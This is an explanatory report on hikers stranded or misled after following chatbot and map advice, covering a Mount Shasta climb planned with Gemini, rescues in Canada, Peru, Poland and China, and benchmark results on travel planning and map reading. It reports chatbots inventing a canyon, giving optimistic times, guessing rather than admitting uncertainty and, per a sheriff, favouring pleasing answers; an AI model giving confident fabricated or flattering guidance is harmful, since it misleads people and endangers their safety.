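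Eight hours from that camp is optimistic but possible. In Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *One day climb of the Clear Creek route* (2019), a climber reports leaving the trailhead at 3 a.m. and reaching the summit by noon, an average of about 850 feet an hour. An outing plan from the Mazamas, a mountaineering club in Portland, Oregon, allowed more than 12 hours for summit day from a higher camp at 9,500 feet, presumably including the descent. If two thirds of that time was for the ascent, the club expected to climb a little under 600 feet an hour. At that pace, the three men would have needed about ten hours from their camp.

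### The pace

The men had to climb 5,779 feet from camp to summit. To do it in eight hours, they needed to average about 720 feet an hour. They averaged about 360, or 350 if they reached the top at 7:30.

| Part of the climb | Height gained | Time | Feet per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camp to 11,000 feet, 3 a.m. to 1 p.m. | 2,600 feet | 10 hours | 260 |
| 11,000 feet to Mushroom Rock, 1 to 3 p.m. | 1,800 feet | 2 hours | 900 |
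| Mushroom Rock to the summit, 3 to 7 p.m. | 1,379 feet | 4 hours | 345 |
| Whole climb | 5,779 feet | 16 hours | 361 |
| Eight-hour plan | 5,779 feet | 8 hours | 722 |
| Pace needed to reach the summit by noon | 5,779 feet | 9 hours | 642 |

The 900 feet an hour in the early afternoon can't be right. A tired party that had averaged 260 feet an hour all morning wouldn't have climbed faster than the fit climber of 2019, especially higher up the mountain. One of the times or heights in the Forest Service's account must be wrong, which is understandable if it came from exhausted people remembering a long day. At a steady pace, the men would have passed 11,000 feet soon after 10 a.m. rather than at 1 p.m.

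The plan was failing in either case, and the hikers could have noticed early. The eight-hour plan required them to be at about 11,000 feet by sunrise, at about 6:35 a.m. They were probably between 9,300 and 9,700 feet, so they had climbed about half the height they should have, or less. They had a phone that could show their position on a map. If they had written down "11,000 feet at sunrise", they would have known about the problem several hours before the debate at 1 p.m.

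A party that is slow at 9,500 feet on Clear Creek should expect to be slower at 13,000, even in daylight, because the terrain gets more difficult and the air gets thinner towards the top. By 11 a.m., when the hikers were due on the summit, they still had roughly 3,000 feet to climb.

### What a noon turnaround would have changed

A turnaround time is the time, chosen before the trip, at which a party heads down wherever it is. On Shasta, the sheriff's office and the rangers recommend noon. In late August, this leaves more than seven and a half hours of daylight for the descent and any rescue. The men's plan was compatible with a noon turnaround, since an eight-hour climb starting at 3 a.m. would have ended at 11 a.m.

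The main advantage of a fixed turnaround time is that tired climbers close to the summit only have to check a watch, not decide whether to continue. By 1 p.m. the men had been climbing for ten hours and had good reason to want to reach the top. At Mushroom Rock they were less than 1,400 feet below the summit, and one of the two parties they met was urging them on. Each decision to continue probably seemed like a small extension of the last one.

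At noon on August 30 the hikers were between 10,700 and 11,700 feet, at least 2,500 feet below the summit. Had they turned around then, they would have had 2,300 to 3,300 feet to descend to camp, in daylight, with a working phone and over ground they had just climbed. On Monday they reached camp five and a half hours after rangers found them at about 11,000 feet, a period that included medical care and two failed hoists, and one man had an injured knee. A descent that began at noon on August 30 and took just as long would have ended at 5:30 p.m., more than two hours before sunset.

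Turning back at 1 p.m. would have worked nearly as well. Turning back at 3 p.m. would still have been reasonable, with more than four and a half hours of light left for a 4,400-foot descent, though a fall or a wrong turn could have used up the spare time. By 7 p.m., the hikers could no longer avoid being on the upper mountain in the dark.

It isn't clear whether the men had heard of the noon rule or whether Gemini mentioned it. If Gemini left it out, that would be a more serious fault than the advice about fats, because a firm turnaround time would have protected the men from a bad estimate.

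Climbers have made the same mistake on this route without a chatbot. In May 2019 a solo climber started at 5:45 a.m., reached the summit by Clear Creek at 6 p.m. in a whiteout, and got lost soon after he started down. Just before 9 p.m. he texted his girlfriend a screenshot showing him on the Wintun Glacier, too far north of the route, according to the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center. In November 2020 three hikers reached the top at about 2:30 p.m., with sunset at around 5. KOBI's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta* reported that on the way down they realized they were running out of time and Googled a faster route. One became separated from the others, and all three spent the night out. RCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) places that search in the Clear Creek area as well.

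### Advice and decisions

The shortage of food and water is the error most clearly linked to Gemini. The hikers and the sheriff's office both attributed it to Gemini, and nobody has offered another explanation. The bad time estimate probably came from Gemini too. The two errors left the men hungry and thirsty on the mountain at night, and may have contributed to their slow pace, since people climb badly when they ration water.

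The men made other choices themselves. They went on at 1 p.m. after discussing whether to stop, and again at Mushroom Rock after climbers who could see them and the mountain had told them to turn around. They relied on one phone and a backup battery, and nobody has mentioned a paper map. Packing the headlamp away was also a poor decision, but an understandable one. They had started more than three hours before sunrise, so the battery may already have been low, and a party expecting to reach the summit by late morning has little reason to carry spares.

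More food and water would have made the night safer and might have helped the men think more clearly, but they would still have been near the summit at sunset with a failing phone. A longer time estimate might have prevented the night out. If they had been told to expect 12 to 16 hours for the ascent, they could have started at midnight, camped higher, or picked another mountain. But the estimate was clearly wrong by breakfast, and they had about twelve more hours to act on that. The advice seems to have made a bad outcome more likely and much more unpleasant, while the decision to keep climbing did more to cause it.

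The hikers said, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking," and most of the coverage repeated the quote. The OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as harm that Gemini indirectly caused. An AI system wrote the entry from news stories, so the entry adds no independent evidence.

Sheriff Jeremiah LaRue told the television station KPTV that AI "tends to want to give you favorable information" and can make people feel invincible, according to Complex. "Go talk to actual people," he said. His advice is sensible if it means phoning the ranger station, as his office recommends. The three hikers did talk to people at Mushroom Rock, but they got opposite answers and followed the one they wanted to hear.

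Caleb Burns, a mountain guide and search and rescue volunteer, was milder. He wrote in SWS Mountain Guides' *The Call Someone Has to Answer* (2026) that the hikers' decisions "weren't the best, or the worst I've seen". He saw nothing wrong with using AI to make a packing list or explain a climbing term, but he said it can't stand at 14,000 feet, notice the weather coming in and decide to go down.

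### What the lead ranger has seen

Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger on Shasta, also divides the blame. "It wasn't terrible information," he told Jefferson Public Radio of what Gemini had given the men, adding that they had "poor mountain sense" and made bad decisions on the climb. His opinion deserves more weight than most because his rangers dealt with the party and he knows the route well. He judged Gemini much less harshly than the sheriff's office did. This may be because he was thinking mainly of the route and the sheriff's office was thinking mainly of the supplies, but neither said so.

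In October, he told Peterson that plenty of people turn up on Shasta without preparing or doing any research at all, and "to these guys' credit, they did try." Then he added, "But I think they kind of turned their brains off." The men had looked up the route and the food, and they had made a high camp and started well before dawn, as people normally do on Clear Creek. He suspects that AI gives inexperienced hikers a bit too much confidence. That could well have happened here, since having a schedule and a packing list may make a group feel more prepared.

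Meyers had not seen visitors get into trouble with AI before 2026. By early September he knew of three incidents, and only the August climb needed a rescue. In another, a woman pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and, as Meyers recalled, told the rangers, "Well, ChatGPT said I could camp here."

In the remaining incident, rangers found a man wandering around a trailhead with a printed map that an AI tool had made. It showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. "It was terrible, like really bad," Meyers said. Of his three examples, this is the clearest case of a tool getting the terrain wrong, and a hiker who trusted such a map higher up could have gone the wrong way without realizing it.

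## Other rescues and wrong directions, 2023 to 2026

Hikers were following false routes on maps before chatbots were available. In 2023, a volunteer rescue team blamed Google Maps alone for a stranding on Mount Fromme, near Vancouver. The case is a useful comparison for four later ones, in Canada, Peru, Poland and China, where people had consulted an AI tool. The evidence is better for Peru, where a guide read a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and for China, where the press printed parts of the conversation. For the Canadian and Polish cases, there is little beyond what the rescuers said afterwards.

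### Mount Fromme, November 2023

Mount Fromme is next to Grouse Mountain. Google Maps used to show a nonexistent trail over the back of Mount Fromme, between the summit and Kennedy Falls. North Shore Rescue said the area had no trails at all, according to Global News' *B.C. hiker lucky to be alive after following non-existent Google Maps trail*. The slope is very steep, with bands of cliff throughout.

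A man called 911 from a cliff there at about 3:15 p.m. on Saturday, November 4. North Shore News' *Trail recommended by Google Maps lures hiker into danger* reported that he was lost but uninjured and that the police called in North Shore Rescue. According to Fox News, he had tried to climb the mountain from the falls, and the team considered him ill-prepared. The helicopter crew couldn't see him through the trees. Outside's *A Hiker Is Lucky to Be Alive After Following a Fake Trail* describes how they lowered two rescuers into the forest below where they thought he was.

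North Shore Rescue blamed Google Maps, and news outlets repeated this with varying confidence. North Shore News stated as fact that the man had followed the map, Outside wrote that he had "apparently" done so, and Fox News wrote that he may have. The rescue team presumably heard this from the man himself.

Other rescues support the team's explanation, since strangers are unlikely to keep choosing the same trackless slope unless something directs them there. In late September the team had hoisted another lost man from a cliff face in the same area. The Independent's *Hiker lucky to be alive after following non-existent trail on Google Maps* described the November rescue as the third time someone had attempted the climb.

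The evidence that the false trail killed someone is much weaker. North Shore Rescue thought it might have led to one death in 2021, but Outside reported no evidence that Google Maps had played a part. OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023), a machine-written database entry, reports this possibility as "at least one fatality". The entry also treats the case as an AI incident because Google uses AI in its maps, although no chatbot was involved.

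Google removed the trail on November 6, two days after the rescue. Global News wrote that the team had "finally" succeeded in getting it removed, so the team had probably asked before, and more than a month had passed since the September rescue. Still, the correction worked for everyone who opened the map afterwards. The rescuers could complain about a particular line because every user saw the same one. With a chatbot, usually only the person who asked sees the mistake, and the next hiker to ask about that mountain may get a better or worse answer.

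### Unnecessary Mountain, April 2025

On April 20, 2025, two hikers called for help on Unnecessary Mountain, which rises about 1,500 metres above the seaside village of Lions Bay. They had walked into snow in flat-soled sneakers and, according to the Squamish Reporter, had become unsteady on the way down. Volunteers from Lions Bay Search and Rescue climbed up to them, gave them proper gear and helped them down safely.

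Brent Calkin, the team's leader, told the Vancouver Sun that the volunteers had asked the pair for their shoe sizes and then carried boots and ski poles up the mountain. Landymore quotes the remark in an article for the technology site Futurism. The emergency was mild compared with a stranding on a cliff, because the hikers could talk to the team and could walk out with help once they had boots.

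They had planned the trip with Google Maps and ChatGPT. Landymore writes that they "heedlessly followed" the advice of both. The team put it more gently in its statement, saying that tools like these "are not always best for backcountry navigation!" It described both as AI tools and didn't distinguish what each had contributed.

Nobody has published the hikers' questions or ChatGPT's replies, so the evidence against the chatbot is weak. Google Maps may have supplied the route and the walking time, while ChatGPT gave a general description. ChatGPT may also have told them to expect snow and wear boots, and they may have ignored the advice or not owned boots.

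Neither tool seems to have sent them the wrong way. They were on a real trail, and their trouble came from the snow and their shoes. If ChatGPT did leave out the snow, the lack of a recent trail report wouldn't excuse the omission. Snow is normal in April near the top of a mountain this high in coastal British Columbia, and a hiker starting from sea level on a mild spring day can easily forget that. One sentence about the season would have been enough warning.

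Google Maps alone can get people into trouble on this mountain. The Howe Sound Crest hikers of July 2026 trusted its walking time for a route that crosses Unnecessary Mountain and involves well over 1,300 metres of climbing, according to the rescue team's description in The Narwhal. The sneaker-wearing pair might therefore have made much the same plan without ChatGPT.

### The "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", 2025

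In 2025, two tourists near Lake Humantay, in the Peruvian Andes, were planning to walk to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a nonexistent attraction they had found through a chatbot. The lake itself is a popular day trip from Cusco. It lies at about 4,200 metres, and visitors usually reach it through the town of Mollepata.

Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a guide who co-founded and directs the local tour company Evolution Treks Peru, overheard them discussing the hike and asked about it. The tourists showed him a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. He told the BBC, as quoted by Mugglehead, that the answer was "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives" but untrue. He said the name combined words from two other places. He didn't identify the chatbot.

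One of the two places was presumably the lake, or the mountain above it that shares its name. The other may have been the Sacred Valley, an Inca farming valley on the other side of Cusco. If so, anyone who had read about the region would have recognized each half of the invented name, which may be why the tourists didn't question it.

The tourists had spent about US$160 to get to a rural road near the supposed canyon. The order of events is a little unclear, because a guide who overhears tourists making plans would normally meet them before they had paid to travel. Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations* describes them as already on their way. The money may have covered transport to the area where Gongora Meza met them, before they had started the walk.

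No one was hurt or had to be rescued, but the trip could have become dangerous. Hikers on a real trail that is too hard at least find that out, but people looking for a place that doesn't exist can't tell when they have gone too far, because they can always suppose the canyon is over the next ridge. At this altitude, a visitor from sea level may also already be short of breath and thinking poorly.

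Gongora Meza sells guided treks, so he has a commercial reason to warn people against planning with a chatbot. But his main claim is easy to check, because a canyon that tourists can visit would be on maps and in guidebooks. He had also read the chatbot's text, while the rescuers on Unnecessary Mountain are not known to have done the same in their case. It is still unclear what the tourists asked. If they had found the name in a video or a social media post and asked the chatbot about it, the chatbot would have added details to a place someone else had invented. That would still be a serious error, but a different one from making up the canyon unprompted.

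### The Polish Tatras, July 2026

The Tatras are a small, steep range on the border between Poland and Slovakia. TOPR, the rescue service on the Polish side, helped 55 people in the first week of July 2026. It went out 25 times on Saturday, July 4, alone. Two of the 55 people were Lithuanian tourists who had wanted a shorter way to the Valley of the Five Polish Ponds, a basin of lakes with a mountain hut.

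WP Tech's *Tatry* (2026) reports that the rescue service TOPR said the tourists had used a suggestion from AI. It pointed them to the Świnicka Ławka, a narrow ledge roughly two thirds of the way up the north face of the mountain Świnica, which is about 350 metres high. Experienced climbers with proper equipment can use the ledge in reasonable safety. The tourists ended up in climbing terrain and got stuck below Niebieska Turnia, a nearby peak, and a helicopter took them out.

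A walker could not tell any of this from the name. *Ławka* is the ordinary Polish word for a bench. A climber would recognize it as a term for a ledge, but a visitor comparing two routes on a plan might notice only that one was shorter.

The ledge is real and may be a shortcut for somebody who can climb. According to TOPR's account, as summarized by WP Tech, the AI tool indicated this way through, but the summary doesn't mention whether it gave a warning. The answer would have been dangerous if it offered the ledge as a quicker path for walkers, but accurate if it described the ledge as a climb, in which case the tourists would have been foolish to go. The tool more likely offered it as a path for walkers, since people who wanted to save time on the way to a hut would probably have been put off by a clear statement that they needed climbing equipment.

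They also may never have reached the ledge. They got stuck below a different peak, so they may have missed the way onto the ledge or left it partway along. In that case, the difficulty of the suggested route was only part of the problem, much as on Crown Mountain.

Details of the story changed from one report to another. WP Tech's report of July 11 mentions only "AI". Five days later, *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026), from the Australian hiking magazine Great Walks, named ChatGPT, and its headline called the Lithuanian hikers Polish. *Don’t trust AI blindly! ChatGPT’s hiking advice leaves two tourists stranded*, from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, also named ChatGPT and dated the call for help to July 4. It cited the news site Cybernews, and its translation rendered Niebieska Turnia as "Nebije Katunya". ChatGPT is a reasonable guess because it is the best-known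 chatbot, but that is also why a writer might have used its name for any chatbot. In Lithuania, Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026) also took the story second-hand, from the Polish portal Onet.

naTemat's later *Zapytali AI o trasę w Tatrach. Skończyło się interwencją śmigłowca TOPR* says the Lithuanians were among the people who ask chatbots for complete plans, divided into hours and mountain huts. This probably never happened, since in the July reports they had only wanted a shorter way. The detailed plan resembles one that a Polish reporter had requested for her own test, and naTemat may have mixed up the two.

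### A reporter's test in November 2026

The reporter Agnieszka Kaszuba revisited the Lithuanians' case in WP Turystyka's *Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry* (2026). She asked Gemini to plan a day's hike in the Slovak Tatras in November. It gave her a route of 14 to 15 kilometres that would take five to six hours to walk, with stops at a lake and a hut, a lunch suggestion and a packing list. The plan allowed for seasonal trail closures and a maintenance break on the cable cars. Kaszuba wrote that at first glance everything was right.

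But she knew the area in every season and thought the times suited summer. With snow and ice on the trails, she would have allowed almost eight hours for the walking alone. The Slovak mountain rescue service rated conditions as bad and warned of very strong wind higher up. The sun set before 4 p.m.

Gemini had suggested starting at 8 a.m. At the pace in its plan, with an hour for lunch and rests, Kaszuba would have been back between 2 and 3 p.m., in daylight. At the pace she considered realistic, with the same hour of stops, she would have been back at about 5 p.m., more than an hour after sunset.

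Gemini's estimate works out at between 2.3 and 3 kilometres an hour, which is slower than the pace Google Maps assumed for the Howe Sound Crest trip, so it had apparently allowed for hills. It hadn't allowed for slower walking on ice, even though it was planning for November and had included the winter closures. Gemini had probably found the maintenance break in a web search, since such breaks change from year to year, and the rescue service's warning was also online.

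Kaszuba tested one chatbot with one request, and the eight hours are her judgment rather than a measurement. But she wrote down what the chatbot told her and compared it with a named source on the conditions, so her test includes details that the rescue stories mostly lack. It also shows how a mostly correct plan can still leave someone on an icy path in the dark.

### Ningbo, August 2026

Two men got into trouble in the mountains of Zhejiang province, in eastern China, within three weeks of each other. The first, from Suzhou, had almost no outdoor experience. After an argument with his wife, he asked a chatbot where he could go to clear his head. It asked about his mood, personality, height and fitness and recommended Tonggongjian, a demanding mountain near Hangzhou, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. On the night of August 12, he was stuck at over 1,300 metres. King of Computer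 Media's *A 57-year-old man got lost hiking and asked an AI for help* (2026) adds that he was injured in a fall, that the summit is at 1,558 metres, and that firefighters took four hours to rescue him.

The questions The Standard lists don't include any about hiking experience, which matters more than his height on a mountain like this. If the account is right, the chatbot matched the man with the wrong mountain despite gathering a good deal of information about him.

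The second man, whom the Chinese press calls Master Yang, was 57, fit and liked sports. On August 30 he climbed a hill in Ningbo's Yinzhou district by the regular path. 凤凰网's *男子听信AI在山里迷路* (2026) gives a full account of what followed, based largely on information from the Ningbo fire service. From the top he took a new way down, following a stream. The route got steadily harder, and he then asked an AI app on his phone how to get down.

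The app answered that going down the gully was the wrong direction and that he should leave the streambed and head for higher ground. He did and found dense bushes on a steep, slippery slope. After going up and down several times, he was exhausted and completely lost, and called for help.

Firefighters went to the position he had sent them and found nobody, and his phone was busy whenever they called. Eventually they got through, had him share his live location, and worked out a new search area from his starting point. They shouted as they went, he shouted back, and they walked him down unharmed. King of Computer Media reports that the search took over an hour, and that it was getting dark and he had no light. The reports don't explain why he wasn't at the first position. He may have kept moving, or the trees may have made his phone's location inaccurate.

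The Chinese reports show that Yang used a chatbot, though they don't name it. They print screenshots captioned as his conversation with the AI, and they describe a later exchange in which he complained to the app, after his rescue, that without its advice he could simply have used navigation. It replied, "Haha, exactly!" and agreed that he should have followed the established route. *Man Lost in Mountain After Following Faulty AI Navigation Advice in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database, has a machine-written summary that attributes the incident to an "AI navigation system", and it lists the industry as "Mobility and autonomous vehicles". The word "navigation" appears in the Chinese headlines because they quote the app's reply, which may be how it got into the OECD summary.

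The reply made the story famous, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot caused the accident, because Yang had left the path and entered the gully before he asked it anything. *男子听信AI抄近道下山* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, says in its headline that he took a shortcut down the mountain because he trusted AI, but its text describes the shortcut as his own idea.

The advice was half right. According to an editor's note in King of Computer Media's article, leaving the gully was correct because it is easy to lose one's footing in a ravine. Streams also tend to run over drops that a walker can't climb down. The chatbot should have told him to go back the way he had come, to the summit and the path he knew. "Higher ground" could mean that, but it could also mean any slope above him, and he took it to mean the nearest one. The chatbot may not have had his location. The reports don't mention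 him sending it, and the chatbot's answer would have fitted almost any wooded gully.

The Ningbo fire service told hikers not to rely on AI alone to judge mountain routes, because its suggestions may not match conditions on the ground. It also told them to keep to established paths and not to invent new ways down. The second warning fits Yang's case better than the first. Using the chatbot probably made a bad descent longer and more tiring, and it kept him from opening the navigation app he later wished he had used.

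### The errors by type

An error is easiest to prove when the tool names a place or trail that doesn't exist, since anyone can check a map or ask a local. Proving that a claim about difficulty, conditions or direction was wrong depends much more on what the hiker asked and on the rest of the tool's output. The Tatra case could also count as a wrong line, because of where the tourists got stuck.

| Type of error | Case | What the tool is said to have got wrong | Who blames it |
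| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented place | Mount Fromme, 2023 (Google Maps, no chatbot) | Showed a trail across trackless cliffs | North Shore Rescue |
| Invented place | Humantay, 2025 (unnamed chatbot) | Described a canyon that doesn't exist | A local guide who read the answer |
| Real route too hard | Tatras, July 2026 (AI tool, perhaps ChatGPT) | Offered walkers a climbers' ledge as a shortcut | TOPR |
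| Missing current conditions | Unnecessary Mountain, April 2025 (Google Maps and ChatGPT) | Left out the snow, though ChatGPT's answer is unpublished | Lions Bay Search and Rescue |
| Wrong position or line | Ningbo, August 2026 (unnamed chatbot) | Sent a lost man uphill without a path to aim for | The hiker and, more generally, the fire service |

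## How chatbot route advice goes wrong and why hikers follow it

If a hiker asks a chatbot to plan a day hike to a particular summit, it replies within seconds with a route, a start time and a packing list. Errors can enter the plan at several stages, starting with the request itself, and most of them don't show in the finished text.

### Details the hiker leaves out

The request doesn't give the month, the hiker's fitness, who else is coming, or whether anyone in the party has scrambled before. A ranger would ask for these details, and a chatbot may too, but chatbots often answer straight away and fill the gaps with whatever is typical of hiking text, probably a fairly fit adult on a dry trail in summer. The reply may not mention any of these assumptions.

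A chatbot's questions help only if they cover the right things and the hiker answers them accurately. The chatbot that recommended Tonggongjian to a novice reportedly asked about his height and fitness, but the reports don't mention any question about experience. The three 20-year-olds on Mount Shasta had overestimated their fitness, according to Peterson, so they might have answered inaccurately if Gemini had asked about it.

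One large test suggests that the best models now fail most often on unstated needs. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 800 travel-planning tasks to 15 AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools over many steps. The agents had to book flights, hotels, cars and attractions from an invented database. A program checked each plan against up to nine kinds of requirement and passed it only if it met all that applied. In 267 of the tasks, no valid plan existed, and the correct response was to say so.

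On the 533 solvable tasks, the best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan 46.2% of the time, while the median agent did so 6.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 met most kinds of requirement in at least 86.7% of the tasks where they applied, but it met needs that the traveller had only implied in just 46.3% of the relevant tasks. For example, if a task involved elderly travellers, the agent had to choose places with the facilities they need.

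A hiker who writes "this is my first mountain" implies a good deal about pace, terrain and when to turn back. The test didn't include hiking, and matching hotels to a list of facilities is simpler than judging what a beginner can climb. But the results suggest that hikers should state these needs explicitly as well as saying they are beginners.

A chatbot should not plan a hike if the route is closed or too hard for the person asking. *Trip+* (2026), a test of travel planning over several turns of conversation, found that models still misjudged when to plan, when to ask for missing details and when to report that a trip was impossible. They also often lost track of needs the user had mentioned earlier. A hiker who mentions a bad knee at the start could, after several changes to the plan, get a route with a long, steep descent.

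### Words instead of terrain

Mapping software stores terrain as a grid of heights. A rise of 10 metres over a horizontal distance of 10 metres is a slope of 45 degrees, which is too steep for ordinary walking. The software can calculate the slope for every square on a mountain, though a coarse grid will miss a small cliff.

A chatbot that answers from its training text works mainly from descriptions such as "follow the ridge, then take the obvious gully on the left". The gully was obvious to the writer, who may have been there in another season, and it is on the right for a hiker coming down. Trip reports also tend to describe only the route the writer took, so the text may contain very little about the places a hiker reaches by going wrong, such as the start of the Widowmaker Arete.

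Chatbots can also confuse places and routes with similar names. British Columbia has more than one Crown Mountain, and routes on the same mountain often share words in their names and appear together in guidebooks and trip reports. A model can combine the approach to one route with the upper part of a neighbouring one, and each sentence will sound right because somebody once wrote something very like it. The "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" looks like this kind of mixture.

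Some chatbots accept a photograph of a map, but they can misread it. *FRIEDA* (2025) tested how well models read real maps, taken from reports on subjects such as geology and city planning. Every question took several steps, such as combining the legend with the scale and the compass direction, and many required more than one map. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.2% correctly and GPT-5 Think 37.2%, while people scored 84.87%.

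In an example from *CartoMapQA* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model read a map's scale correctly but mismeasured the length of a path, so a hiker who checked only the scale would have missed the error.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones probably read maps better. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results from a trial test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could do most of the basic tasks, and the firm was adding harder ones. But this is a robotics test, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can tell a scramble from a climb on a contour map.

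### Conditions that change

If a chatbot doesn't check current web pages, its plan will leave out current snow conditions and closures. Even if it does search, it may not look for the right information, or may find it but not change the plan accordingly.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LiveGeo*. They used real map data to simulate six cities, including London, Tokyo and Cape Town, and gave nine models tools for checking routes, traffic, weather and closures. The 1,237 tasks included identifying a place from clues, arranging dinner for people starting from different places, and finding somewhere safe to stay late at night.

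The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded on 27.8% of the tasks in which conditions stayed the same. The nine models averaged 23.5% at identifying places and 12.9% on tasks that required them to consider safety. Zhou and colleagues classified the failures and found that the most common type, at 37.3%, was a claim unsupported by anything the model had looked up, even though the models had access to live information.

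The experiment with changing conditions is closer to a hiker's problem. For 149 tasks, the researchers ran a second version in which something relevant changed along the way, such as a road or restaurant closing. The average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes also occurred. Models made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. After a relevant change, they checked the affected item in only about a fifth of cases.

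Telling the models about changed conditions only partly solved the problem. Three of them averaged 21.9% under fixed conditions, 16.3% when told about every relevant change, and 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves. In some runs, the model reported a change correctly and then chose a plan that didn't account for it.

Gemini made a similar error in Kaszuba's test, when it accounted for winter closures in the Tatras but gave summer walking times. A hiker who saw the closures in the plan would have had some reason to think the walking times were for winter too.

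The percentages from *LiveGeo* don't show how likely a hiking plan is to be bad. Its tasks were in cities and had strict requirements, so a plan could fail over a detail that a traveller would easily fix. The drop when conditions changed is more informative, because the task and the starting conditions were the same in both versions. That drop may understate the problem for hikers. The models in the test could keep checking until they finished, whereas someone who gets a plan on Thursday and hikes on Saturday may not ask again.

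### Times and supplies taken from averages

When asked how long a climb takes, a model tends to give a time that is common in its sources. Many parties need longer than even an accurate average. Published times are also probably faster than average, because hikers who turned back or finished after dark have less reason to post theirs. The climber who wrote up Clear Creek in 2019, for example, was much faster than the Roseville party.

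Small errors of this kind add up. For example, a party might leave at 9 a.m. on a route that most sources describe as a six-hour round trip, in early October, when the sun sets at about 6:45 p.m. near Vancouver. The party is 30% slower than the people who wrote the descriptions, snow adds another 20%, and stops take an hour.

| Assumption | Total time | Back at the trailhead | Water at half a litre an hour |
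| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published time | 6 hours | 3:00 p.m. | 3 litres |
| Party 30% slower | 7 hours 48 minutes | 4:48 p.m. | 3.9 litres |
| Snow adds 20% | 9 hours 22 minutes | 6:22 p.m. | 4.7 litres |
| One hour of stops | 10 hours 22 minutes | 7:22 p.m. | 5.2 litres |

None of the corrections is large, but together they turn a mid-afternoon finish into a walk in the dark with too little water.

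### How often models guess

Guesses in a chatbot's route plan look just like well-supported statements. A guidebook author who was unsure of a detail would probably say so or leave it out.

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess by asking them difficult factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, rather than admitting it doesn't know, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The autumn figures below are for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at their highest effort setting and Google's at a high one. The October figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the spring ones from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

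| Company | Spring 2026 | Late October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6 Astra: 50% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 55% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% | |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% | |

The 59% rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to less than 5% of all the questions. GPT-5.5 had almost the same accuracy, 57%, but gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. The two models could recall about the same amount, but GPT-5.5 guessed far more often when it couldn't recall the answer.

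The spring and autumn columns aren't strictly comparable because in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and revised others. Even so, the table gives little support to the idea that every new model guesses less. Google's rate fell sharply, but Anthropic's rose, as did OpenAI's between October and November.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames chatbots' habit of guessing on how the industry grades its models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. A student taking such a test should guess rather than leave a question blank, and companies that train models to score well on these tests encourage the models to guess too.

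No report names the model version that any of the rescued hikers used, so nobody can look up its rate. Google was still offering Gemini 4 only to selected users at the end of October, so the men on Mount Shasta in August almost certainly had an older model. The test also measures general recall, and its questions may be harder than questions about a famous trail or easier than questions about an obscure ridge. A chatbot that reads a good web page also has less need to guess.

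### Matching the words to the ground

Even a perfect description can lead a hiker to the wrong place, because the hiker still has to decide on the mountain which gully, boulder or side path it refers to. The chatbot normally doesn't help with this. It receives the hiker's position only if the hiker or the phone sends it, and it can't correct a wrong turn that nobody has reported.

Hikers are also slow to discover mistakes in written directions. If the plan mentions a stream after the fork and no stream appears, the hiker may suppose that it has dried up or is around the next corner. The 16-year-old on Crown Mountain realized only gradually that he was off course. By the time a hiker is sure of the mistake, the ground may be too steep to descend.

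A trail app shows the error much sooner, because the hiker can compare a live position with a recorded track. The phone can find its position by satellite without mobile coverage. A hiker walking at 2 kilometres an hour on a path that leaves the correct one at an angle of 20 degrees will be 30 metres from the track in less than three minutes, a gap that is easy to see on a zoomed-in map.

But the hiker has to look at the screen, and should download the map before losing coverage. The phone also has to be working. On Shasta, the phone with AllTrails on it died during the descent, when the men most needed it. Satellite positions are usually accurate to within several metres in the open, but rock walls block some signals and reflect others, so the error can be much larger under a cliff, where a ridge and a gully may be only a short distance apart.

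A track may also have been recorded in August on a slope that is icy in May. A hiker's live position can show that they have left the route, but not whether the way back is safe. For someone already on a ledge, it is mainly useful for telling rescuers where to go.

A hiker with a signal can send a chatbot coordinates or a photograph and ask where to go. A photograph may work near a distinctive landmark, but in a wooded gully like the one in Ningbo, it mostly shows trees, which do little to identify the location.

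### Why hikers follow the advice

Hikers often have evidence against a bad plan well before they get into trouble, such as visible snow or a pace slower than the schedule. Experiments on people who take advice from AI help explain why hikers may follow the plan anyway, though none of the experiments took place outdoors.

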